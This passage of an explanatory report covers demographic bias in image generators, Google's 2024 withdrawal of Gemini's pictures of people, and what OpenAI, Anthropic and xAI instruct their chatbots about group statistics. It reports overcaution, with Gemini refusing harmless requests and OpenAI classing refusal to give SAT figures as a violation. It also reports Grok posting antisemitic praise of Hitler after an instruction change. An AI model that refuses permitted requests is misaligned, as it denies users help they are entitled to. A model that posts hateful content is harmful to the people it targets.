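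4o produced both sexes for only 46% of prompts. If women make up 15% of the pictures for a prompt, 20 attempts will include at least one woman 96% of the time (1 − 0.85²⁰). Even at 5%, the figure is 64%. This is further evidence that 4o exaggerated the imbalances in occupations, unless OpenAI's test consisted largely of extremely lopsided ones.

Results for the same product can vary widely with the prompts. OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 showed mostly women in its early trial, but 86% men in the 2025 tests. Choi and colleagues found 78.3% women among its images of critical care physicians in 2024. The early trial used an unfinished version and whatever users requested, while the later tests used set prompts. None of these figures measures how often DALL-E 3 draws women in general.

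In the 2025 document, OpenAI writes that its data do not imply a single "correct" balance. But it also plans to increase entropy, which is highest when every group has an equal share, and it uses entropy to track progress. Its eventual goal is different, because it wants default pictures to better suit each user's location. If OpenAI met that goal, the mix of people would differ between Lagos and Oslo, and high entropy would be the wrong test for both.

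OpenAI makes an exception where demographic variation would be a mistake. It tested its image generators on prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expects every picture to show the same demographic traits. DALL-E 3 matched those traits 92% of the time and 4o 97%. Errors of this kind led Google to withdraw Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024.

Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, includes measurements of demographic representation. They therefore don't show whether men still make up about 79% of the people in images generated from prompts like those OpenAI used in 2025. The safety tests in both cards concern pictures that violate OpenAI's policies, such as sexual or hateful ones. OpenAI released a newer model, Images 2.6, in November. By then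 people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### Do untreated generators exaggerate the workforce?

The model's pictures usually don't match the workforce, although the comparisons by Contreras and by Gupta and Brown show that they don't always exaggerate its imbalances. If the pictures did match, a developer might prefer to leave the model unchanged.

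Skin tone in generated images varies with the status of the job. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) tested a version of Stable Diffusion by generating 50 headshots for each of 30 occupations. Software sorted the faces into the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from lightest to darkest. In high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, 69% of the people shown had the second-lightest type, and under 2% had either of the two darkest. In low-status jobs such as janitor and farm worker, over 48% had one of the two darkest types.

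Nizam and Davis did not compare these results with the skin tones of real workers, for which there are no standard statistics. But they also tested prompts unrelated to work. For emotional prompts such as "a smiling person", over 80% of the people in the images had one of the two lightest skin types. Reproducing the base rates of particular jobs would not explain that result.

It is harder to say that the model has amplified the imbalance in its training data. Seshadri and colleagues argue that part of the measured amplification comes from mismatches between prompts and training captions. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of engineers, 30 of them women. The captions mention sex for 27 of the women ("a female engineer") but for only 21 of the 70 men. The other 52 pictures, 3 of which show women, are captioned "an engineer". A model that matched the proportions in those 52 pictures exactly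 would show 6% women when a user typed "an engineer". This looks like severe amplification compared with the 30% in the full set, but the model has reproduced the proportions in the pictures whose captions match the prompt.

Nizam and Davis offer a similar explanation for skin tone. They argue that captions seldom mention light skin in pictures of high-status jobs, because people treat it as the default, but mention dark skin more often. Asking for dark skin therefore has a strong effect, while asking for light skin has little. In their tests, two earlier correction methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, overcorrected so much that the results were less even than with no correction. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin.

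The objection matters for choosing a remedy, because if captions are the cause, better captions might help more than a new training method. But the objection doesn't make the pictures more accurate. The user in the example still sees 6% women, although women made up 30% of the training pictures and may make up some other share of the real workforce.

### Three targets for one prompt

Nizam and Davis let the user decide what counts as a fair mix. Their system asks a language model for the demographic make-up of the group in the prompt, along with its sources and a confidence score. It then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among these prompts according to the target. The system records the target, so anyone can check the results against it. The error is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² over all groups, where pᵢ is a group's share of the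 pictures and qᵢ is its share of the target.

In the paper's example for "doctor", the language model returns 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The table applies three targets to a batch of 100 pictures. In the last column, the user has chosen a mix halfway between the first two targets, one of the settings that Nizam and Davis tested.

| Doctors | Equal shares | Real statistics | User's choice (halfway) |
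|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 55 | 40 |
| Asian | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| Black | 25 | 6 | 16 |
| Other | 25 | 19 | 22 |

Equal shares depend on the list of groups. If the language model had split "other" into two groups, each of the five would get 20 pictures. "Other" is also a census category that gives an image model very little information about what to draw. Still, the method made the distribution of skin tones much more even. With equal shares as the target, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030 in the version of Stable Diffusion used for the main experiments, and from 0.029 to 0.007 in DALL-E 2. Before the correction, DALL-E 2 had the most even distribution of the four models. OpenAI's own adjustments may be part of the reason, although the researchers did not test this.

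The loss in picture quality appears to be small. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four image generators that use a language model to interpret prompts against four others, none of them made by OpenAI. The first group departed further from equal shares. Removing the system prompt weakened the link between neutral job titles and gender, so the instructions given to a prompt rewriter can add stereotypes as well as remove them.

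Their correction, FairPro, has the language model identify likely stereotypes in each request and write new instructions to avoid them, while keeping any trait the user specified. On a standard test of how well pictures follow prompts, one model's score fell from 0.877 to 0.874 and another's from 0.785 to 0.784. Computing time rose by 5% and 23%. But the test covers general image composition, so it would not detect a picture showing four times as many Black doctors as the statistics suggest. That inaccuracy would be the main drawback for someone illustrating an article about today's medical workforce.

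**Real statistics** avoid that error but require suitable data. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a generator's images are from any chosen reference population. It calculates the gap for every group considered, including combinations such as older Black women, and reports the largest. The reference can be an evenly balanced set of faces or a country's labour statistics.

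One of their tests shows how hard it can be to find the right reference. They asked an older version of Stable Diffusion for a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were women, and it showed mostly men. A method that corrected the output toward equal shares of men and women came within 0.03 of an even split, but was still 0.32 away from a reference made up of Google's top 100 images. The researchers describe that reference as women only, but an evenly split set would then have been much further away. By the paper's formula, the score implies a reference with about 65% women, so search results were again an imperfect record of who did the job.

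Matching one trait can also leave others badly skewed. For seven professions, a method that corrected only gender reduced the gender gap from 1.18 to 0.27 on the researchers' scale, but the combined gap for gender, age and race fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. The researchers' method, which retrains the model to match the reference, reduced the combined gap to 0.25. The pictures fitted their prompts almost as well as before (0.30 instead of 0.31 on a common similarity score). The experiment used a balanced reference, so it gives little evidence about what is lost when a model matches real statistics.

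Some prompts have no suitable statistics. Nizam and Davis instruct the language model to return no figures for "a happy person". They also decline to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", because those records partly reflect where and whom the police choose to investigate. In such cases, their system defaults to equal shares of the six skin types.

Users can choose a target that suits the purpose of the picture, such as a recruitment poster or a chart of current staff. The experiments suggest that they would get roughly what they asked for. With the halfway target, about 48% of the people in high-status jobs had light skin, 26% medium and 26% dark. When the researchers set an extreme target of 80% Black people, 86% of the faces had the darkest skin type. The researchers did not test the statistics alone as a target.

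Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the same control would let a user exclude a group entirely. The control also requires users to have a target in mind, so the developer still has to supply a default when someone types only "a doctor."

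## Google's withdrawal of Gemini's pictures of people in 2024

When Google's chatbot Gemini began to generate pictures of people in February 2024, Google had to choose a default for their sex and race. It withdrew the feature three weeks later because Gemini had varied both even in historical scenes where the facts were well known.

### From launch to withdrawal

Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then called Bard, in *Bard's latest updates* at the start of February 2024. The images were generated by Imagen 2, Google's image model at the time. The announcement describes safeguards against violent and sexual images and against pictures of named people, but does not mention the mix of people that users would see. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on February 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

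Users soon posted historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) lists Black versions of America's Founding Fathers, a woman as pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often failed to produce pictures of white people when users asked for them.

In an early statement reported by Tech.co, Google said Gemini was supposed to show a "wide range of people" but had missed the mark in this case. On February 22, the company paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, published an explanation the next day.

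Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, conceded in a memo to staff on February 27 that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". Semafor printed the memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024). The memo covered Gemini's written answers as well as its pictures. One written answer had equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

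### Why the same rule works for a doctor and fails for a soldier

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which would explain the inaccurate pictures of soldiers and founders. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

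Raghavan did not say what the tuning involved. Google may have trained the model differently or used software to add words to users' prompts, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. A simple hypothetical rule illustrates the problem. Whenever a request mentions a person without stating sex or race, the rule picks both at random from a list.

With "a doctor", the rule works as follows:

1. It checks the request and finds no sex or race.
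2. It picks "Asian" and "woman", and sends the image model a request for an Asian woman who is a doctor.
3. The model draws her. Many doctors are Asian women, so the picture is plausible. Over many requests the pictures show a wide mix of people, and none of them is false.

With "a German soldier in 1943", the steps are the same:

1. The rule again finds no sex or race in the request.
2. It picks "Asian" and "woman" again.
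3. The model draws an Asian woman in German uniform. Apart from some foreign volunteers, Germany's soldiers in 1943 were white, and they were men, so the picture is badly misleading.

The mistake happens at the first step, where the rule treats a trait as open because the user didn't mention it, even though the country and date almost settle it here. A generic prompt such as "a doctor" leaves the reference population open, so a developer can reasonably choose among several target distributions. But a historical prompt usually specifies one population, whose base rates may be close to 0% or 100%.

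Such a rule would almost always fail. If it chose evenly among four races and two sexes, one picture in eight would show a white man, and a batch of four would show only white men about once in 4,000 tries (1/8⁴). Even a rule that changed just 10% of pictures would put at least one wrong person in 34% of batches (1 − 0.9⁴). With many people using the product, embarrassing examples were bound to turn up quickly.

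According to Raghavan, Gemini should follow the request when a user asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", and should be accurate about people in particular historical or cultural settings. Traits stated in a prompt are easy to detect, but detecting implied ones takes knowledge of the world. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes traits that follow from the meaning of a word ("actress"), from the rules of an institution (the pope must be a man) and from the record of who has belonged to a group (no woman has been US president). None of these applies to a word like "farmer".

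Some historical prompts are hard to classify even with good knowledge of history. Friedrich and colleagues list "Roman legionary" among the prompts with an assigned race, although Rome recruited legionaries in North Africa and the Near East as well as in Europe. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) used prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century", which gives a date but no place. Most people alive then were Asian or African, so varied pictures would be more accurate than pictures of only white Europeans. The study tested three open image models, which anyone can run without a company's added instructions. Their pictures also failed to match plausible historical demographics, as estimated by a language model. Leaving out diversity instructions therefore doesn't guarantee accurate pictures of the past.

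### Error, ideology or a reasonable aim

People disagreed about what the episode revealed about Google. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thought that it "isn't really about bias". In his view, Google had hurried to compete and made technical errors in the guardrails on top of its models, and nobody there had meant to draw a female pope or Black Vikings. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* also blames technical errors and "brittle solutions". It argues that commentators who saw a "woke conspiracy" were expressing older fears of white people being replaced.

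Musk and other critics called Google "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Other conservatives accused the company of bias against white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said Gemini often downplayed or even ignored them. In a letter, the office of Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked whether Google would commit to "prioritizing factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" when it trained future models. This view later reached federal policy, when a 2025 White House order on AI for government agencies cited such pictures.

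Raghavan apologised for the results, which he called "embarrassing and wrong", but defended the aim. He still thought that a request for football players should produce a range of people. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* contrasts critics who blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture with others who saw an imperfect attempt made in good faith.

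These readings overlap more than the argument at the time suggested. Google made a value judgement in wanting varied pictures of doctors, and an engineering mistake in failing to limit the rule. The ideological charge can be a claim about Google's priorities, without implying that anyone there wanted pictures of Black Nazis. Some evidence supports this. A tester who typed "a pope" or "a Viking" could have found the fault in minutes, so Google had probably tested more thoroughly for too little variety than for too much. But a company in a hurry might have missed the fault whatever its politics.

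The refusals are harder to explain as an honest mistake. If Gemini had simply been too cautious about race, it should have refused requests for Black people about as often as requests for white people. The press reports describe refused requests for white people, but users chose which screenshots to post, so the screenshots can't show how often each kind of request failed. A proper test would repeat the same request many times for each race and change nothing else. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group, but he gave no refusal rates.

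### The factuality tax

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much diversity instructions reduced the historical accuracy of generated images. They tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 but could not include Gemini, because Google had switched off its ability to generate pictures of people.

They first needed a set of historical groups with known demographics. They built it in four steps:

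1. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed famous events from various periods and cultures, along with three kinds of participants in each.
2. Software searched Wikipedia for passages on who those participants were.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and recorded which races or sexes took part, and which was the most common.
4. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The finished benchmark has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on sex. For each one, the researchers asked the image generators to show the faces of representative participants, with and without one of two diversity instructions. One instruction asked for people from diverse groups, and the other introduced the idea that anyone can have the role regardless of race or sex. A classifier sorted the faces into seven races and two sexes.

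One of the accuracy scores is the share of groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose a picture of the Founding Fathers shows white, Black and East Asian men. It correctly includes white people and leaves out four other groups, so five of the seven groups are correct and the picture scores 71%. It also shows three groups where there should be one, which gives an excess diversity of (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

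The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race. The rows with a diversity instruction are averages of the two versions, calculated from the paper's figures.

| DALL-E 3, race (Wan and colleagues) | Groups correctly included or left out | Accuracy on the most common group | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 77.4% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 72.2% | 29.7% |
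| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 78.5% | 22.3% |
| Plus facts recalled by a language model | 63.5% | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| Plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 79.6% | 14.7% |

The diversity instructions reduced Stable Diffusion's accuracy on racial groups from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and to 58.6% with the other. The other generator's accuracy fell more, by about 8 percentage points. Even without the instructions, both generators were wrong about more than a third of the groups, although errors by the face classifier may account for part of that.

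The paper's summary gives more dramatic figures, an 11% fall in accuracy and a 182% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity. The 182% is the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3, two for race (50% and 63%) and two for sex (both above 300%). The race results are a better guide. The increases for sex are so large mainly because DALL-E 3's excess diversity on sex started at only 5.2%, and one of the sex results is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four of the paper's measures, probably because of a copying error.

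Increasing diversity did not always reduce accuracy. The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of the DALL-E 3 cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. Some historical groups were mixed, so a more varied picture of them can be more accurate.

To restore accuracy, the researchers had a language model look up who took part in the event and add those facts to the prompt, while keeping the diversity instruction. With facts from Wikipedia, accuracy on racial groups rose to 69.0%, 4 points higher than without the diversity instruction. For sex, the retrieved facts brought accuracy to between 77.5% and 79.3%, about the same as DALL-E 3's 78.4% without the instruction. Telling the language model to reason step by step recovered most of the accuracy lost on race but little of that lost on sex. In some cases, its reasoning stated that only men had taken part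 but still called for adding women, in line with the diversity instruction.

The gain from Wikipedia is probably somewhat overstated. The remedy built its searches the same way the researchers had when they created the answer key, so it was often reading the passages behind the "correct" answers. An independent set of labels, perhaps by historians, would be a harder test. Even with the facts in the prompt, DALL-E 3 was wrong about 31% of the racial groups. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can ask for variety without giving up historical accuracy if the system checks the facts first.

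### What Google changed

Google brought back pictures of people in late August 2024, along with a new image model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying subscribers would get them first, in English, with more users and languages to follow. Gemini would still not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors.

Google credited technical improvements, better test sets, "clear product principles" and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Pichai had promised roughly the same things in February. But Google didn't set out the principles in the post or explain how Gemini now distinguishes a historical request from a generic one. It also gave no figures for false pictures or mistaken refusals, so outside tests are the main evidence on whether the changes worked.

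Friedrich and colleagues tested Imagen 3 and eight other models on 60 prompts, with 100 pictures for each, and scored them on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the pictures, so a model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of one half on sex. Recall is the share of the groups belonging in the pictures that the model shows. A model that draws only male chief executives has perfect precision but a recall of one half.

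Imagen 3 had high precision, so it seldom repeated the February 2024 fault of adding people who didn't belong. But it had low recall, so its pictures again had too little variety, an older fault. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall of the nine models but was more prone to adding people who didn't belong. The Imagen 3 results are for the image model alone, and the Gemini app may add its own instructions.

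The same study suggests that Google could have corrected one fault without introducing the other. The researchers asked a language model, Llama 3, several times which sexes and races fit each prompt, and took the majority answer. They then added those traits to the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which improved both precision and recall. Varying sex and race at random, regardless of the prompt, lowered precision, much as the imaginary rule for doctors and soldiers would.

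### Google's image models in 2025 and 2026

A later audit got almost exactly the kind of pictures that Raghavan had said users probably didn't want when they asked for someone walking a dog. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) for 1,600 photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being". Software classified 95.9% of the people as white, 93.7% as women, and none as Black or Asian. When the prompt used "someone", it classified 99.5% as women.

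Measured skin colour varied more than the racial labels did. Nano Banana's people had darker skin on average than those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and included more medium tones. Balestri thinks make-up on the many women may explain part of this difference. GPT Image 1.5 was just as skewed towards white people, at 96.9%, but 70.6% of its people were men. No labour statistics or population figures would justify opposite gender defaults for the same four prompts.

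A prompt that names a place gives a model more information about whom to depict. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used Imagen 4 Fast, a cheaper version of a later Google model, to generate 100 pictures for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. They then compared the pictures with US census data. Only 172 of the 15,000 pictures showed people whom the classifier labelled Black. The model underrepresented Black people whenever their true share was above 5%, and the gaps were largest for places and surnames where that share was over 40%. For "A person from Baltimore", a city with a Black majority, the model produced far too many white people.

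The average distance between Imagen 4 Fast's pictures and the census was 0.31, meaning about 31% of the pictures would need to show someone of a different race to match. Flux Schnell, a model from a small German company, had the same score, and a version of Stable Diffusion did worse at 0.45. These totals are approximate because the classifier's labels often differed from those of human raters on who looked Hispanic, but the finding about Black people is more reliable.

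Mucher and colleagues don't treat matching the census as a goal, since a school might not want its pictures of lawyers to reflect a profession that is only 5% Black. That concern applies less to pictures of a city such as Baltimore, because showing it as mostly white is inaccurate and nobody would choose that as an aspiration.

Occupational stereotypes persist too. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from university course materials and generated 10 pictures per prompt with each of two models, Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2. They counted men in 76% of Imagen 4's pictures of one person, close to the 74% of US computer science undergraduates who are men. But the share of men varied by topic. For prompts about programming alone, Imagen 4 drew 45 men, no women and 3 people whose sex was unclear, while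 all 10 people in its pictures about using AI were women. About 95% of the lone figures had light skin. GPT Image 2 drew men in 93% of its pictures of one person.

Group pictures were more varied, but less so for Google's Imagen 4 than the paper's text suggests. The text describes both models as strongly tending to mix skin tones in groups. In the paper's table, 91% of the people in GPT Image 2's group pictures were in groups with mixed skin tones, compared with only 44% for Imagen 4.

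None of these 2026 audits used requests like the ones that caused the trouble in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how Google's current models draw popes or German soldiers. The models also change quickly. Google followed Nano Banana with Nano Banana Pro, built on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *Google launches Nano Banana Pro image model*. Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* describes an even newer version as the company's best image model.

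New methods for adding variety could repeat Gemini's 2024 mistake. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) has a language model rewrite prompts using about 1,200 recorded facts about stereotypes and cultures. The researchers tested it on eight image generators, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. It produced a more even mix of people on most of them, although some results got worse on Gemini 3 Pro. The method preserves any sex or race that the user states, and aims for equal shares when a prompt states neither. That rule would apply to "a German soldier in 1943". The method also checks that a rewritten prompt is culturally appropriate and close to the original in meaning, which might catch the error, but the researchers tested the method only on prompts about occupations.

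## What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI tell their chatbots about group differences

A question about how test scores differ between ethnic groups has a published answer, unlike a request for a picture of an imaginary doctor. A chatbot that refuses to give the figures, or changes them, fails the user. It is harder to decide what to add about the causes, and how to respond if the user wants to apply the figures to one person. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published instructions relevant to such questions, and OpenAI's are the most specific.

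### OpenAI's two examples

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) has a short section called "Uphold fairness" that tells the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When the model helps someone make a decision, it must not discriminate based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context requires it, as with a service with an age limit. It must also apply the same standards to similar cases.

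In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to mark a proof of the Pythagorean theorem from 1 to 5. The proof is by a student called Mike, and the model gives it a 5. When the user submits the same proof under the name Maria, the model must give it a 5 again, and OpenAI lists a mark of 4.5 as a violation.

In the second, a user asks how scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, break down by ethnicity and by parents' education. The model should look up the figures and give them. OpenAI's sample answer gives 2024 averages from the College Board, which runs the test. They include 1228 for Asian students, 1083 for white students, 961 for students whose parents finished high school and 903 for those whose parents did not. OpenAI treats refusing to answer as a violation and labels it "Unwilling to discuss facts".

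The two examples show the difference between reporting a statistic and applying it to a person. A group's average is the answer to the SAT question, but a chatbot should not use one to mark Maria's work, because it can read her proof.

That also makes the first example an easy one. When the evidence about a person is incomplete, a group average can improve a prediction, and the fairness rule then has a cost in accuracy. Test scores are a good illustration because they depend partly on luck. In the 1920s the psychologist Truman Kelley proposed estimating a person's true level as

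r × score + (1 − r) × group average,

where r is the test's reliability, from 0 (pure luck) to 1 (no luck at all). Suppose two students both score 1200 on a test with a reliability of 0.9. One belongs to a group that averages 1228, the other to a group that averages 1083. The formula gives estimates of about 1203 and 1188. If its assumptions hold, these estimates will be closer to the truth on average than the raw scores. But the second student has lost about 15 points to the first because of how other people did.

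OpenAI's rule forbids that adjustment because the two students did equally well and differ only in group. With a complete proof, r is effectively 1 and the adjustment disappears, so the Mike and Maria example does not test whether the model would give up some accuracy to treat people alike.

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its examples often use hard prompts near "an important decision boundary". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The same criticism fits the older example of the two proofs. A harder example would give the model two applicants' names and a single unreliable test score for each.

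OpenAI also gives its rules different levels of authority. The fairness section is at the highest level, "root", so neither users nor the developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can override it. An explicit instruction can, however, override the rule to take an objective point of view. A developer can therefore have the model argue against affirmative action (one of OpenAI's examples) but cannot have it mark Maria down.

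The SAT example is in the root-level fairness section, which is slightly odd. Its placement there would make refusing to give the averages as serious as marking Maria down, yet the general rule against avoiding sensitive topics, "No topic is off limits", is only a "guideline", the weakest level, which context alone can override. The most sensible reading is that an app for teaching algebra may decline the SAT question as off topic, but no app should decline it because the topic is ethnicity.

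### The added sentence about causes

The sample SAT answer ends with a sentence the user did not ask for, which attributes the differences in scores to "a complex interplay of underlying factors", including socioeconomic status and access to good education.

There is a reasonable case for adding something to a bare table of scores by ethnicity, because readers may otherwise treat ethnicity as the cause. The user also asked about parents' education, and the answer shows a 58-point gap between students whose parents finished high school and those whose parents did not. That gap is at least consistent with the claim that family circumstances matter.

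The sentence is still the weakest part of the answer. It makes a causal claim but comes after the sample's citation, so the reader can't tell whether the source supports it. Both factors it names are social conditions. Few researchers doubt that such conditions are associated with test scores, but there is disagreement about how much of the gap between ethnic groups they explain. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering users. Someone who thinks that study habits or the design of the test matter more could fairly object that the answer steers users in this way.

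The figures in the answer also don't show how far parents' education explains the differences between ethnic groups. They give averages by ethnicity and, separately, by parents' education, but not how many students in each ethnic group have parents at each level of education. Even with those numbers, a reader could establish only a correlation.

A different caveat would protect readers from the same mistake without taking a side. The model could point out three easily checked facts: the averages cover only students who took the test, individual scores in all the groups overlap widely, and the table doesn't show why the averages differ.

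OpenAI's demand for consistency should apply to caveats too. Men die in traffic accidents much more often than women, and a chatbot asked for those figures could add that the causes are complex. If it adds such caveats only for certain groups, users will reasonably conclude that the developer finds facts about those groups more awkward.

### How OpenAI's wording changed from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the spec's default behaviours included "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" and, separately, taking an objective point of view.

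OpenAI released the second version of its Model Spec in February 2025. *Sharing the latest model spec* described it as embracing "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. By the October 2025 version, the heading on fairness was "Uphold fairness" and did not mention kindness. "Uphold" is a more demanding verb than "encourage", and fairness is easier to test than kindness, because anyone can submit the same proof to a chatbot under two names and compare the marks.

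On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the old and new chapters. "Minimize harm" replaced "Stay in bounds", the chapter that contained the fairness rule in 2025, and "Be honest and transparent" replaced "Seek the truth together".

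Much of the framework around the fairness rule has survived. Root-level rules still override all others. According to Mowshowitz, the "red line" principles, which include a promise not to let the models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", are unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the objective point of view remains the default. Neither news report mentions the fairness rule, so it is unclear from them whether the example of Mike, Maria and the SAT scores remains in the new version. Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which makes a reversal on fairness unlikely.

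The new version clarifies that users can still ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. ChatGPT can draw on memories of earlier conversations, so it may be able to infer a user's politics. Under this rule, a user who has complained about immigration and one who volunteers for a refugee charity should get the same crime figures. OpenAI had already written in March 2026 that factual answers "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that anyone who wants a different stance should have to ask for it openly.

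OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so testing is needed to find out whether they state such statistics in practice. The published text still helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". Under the 2025 text, for example, a refusal by ChatGPT to give SAT averages by ethnicity would be a bug. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new version's balance.

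### Anthropic's constitution and its work on even-handedness

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, its family of models. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and uses it in training, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. It covers the general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

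In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics. It also asks Claude to use neutral terms, present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and generally keep its political opinions to itself. In the section on honesty, Anthropic rules out giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

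Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists equal and fair treatment of individuals among the many values Claude should weigh. It also bars businesses that build products with Claude from using it to discriminate illegally against their users.

It contains no rule or example about average test scores, crime rates or other statistics on social groups, so Claude has to work out the answer from more general principles. In OpenAI's two cases, accuracy and the ban on evasive answers both support giving the SAT figures, and fair treatment supports giving Maria the same mark as Mike. It is less clear whether Claude should add the caveat about causes. Being comprehensive might require one, but presenting several perspectives would mean not naming only social conditions.

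Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's approach makes it easier for outsiders to spot when a chatbot mishandles group statistics. Anthropic's approach may work better in cases nobody anticipated, such as the two applicants with unreliable scores, but it gives critics fewer specific rules to cite when Claude answers badly.

Anthropic's separate work on political even-handedness doesn't fill the gap. In November 2025 the company described a test that gives a chatbot pairs of requests on the same issue, written from opposing political positions. Another model then compares the two answers for qualities such as depth and willingness to engage. The test is a good way to find chatbots that give one side a fuller answer than the other.

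But a chatbot can treat both political sides the same and still be wrong, for example if it tells users on both sides that a figure is 20% when the source gives 33%. Some questions about groups also have no natural counterpart for the other side. The facts about crime may suit one side and the facts about discrimination in hiring the other, and a chatbot that tried to please both equally would have to distort one set or the other. A test of how chatbots handle group statistics therefore needs correct answers to compare theirs with.

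In late 2025, Anthropic published instructions telling Claude to be wary of humour and creative writing based on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups. This guidance applies to invented people, as in image generation, while the general rules on accuracy cover factual questions.

### Grok's instructions and the posts of July 2025

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that later sued Colorado over the state's AI law, took a more combative approach with its chatbot, Grok. It began to publish Grok's standing instructions in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. In early July, xAI added a line saying that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated. Other lines told Grok to look for sources representing all sides and to assume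 that viewpoints from the media were biased.

On July 8, Grok's account on the social network X published antisemitic posts in which it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. That same day, xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims.

xAI apologised on July 12 and gave a different cause. By its account, the failure happened like this:

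1. Late on July 7, xAI updated software that supplies instructions to Grok's account on X. The update brought some outdated instructions back into use.
2. These told Grok to "tell it like it is", not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.
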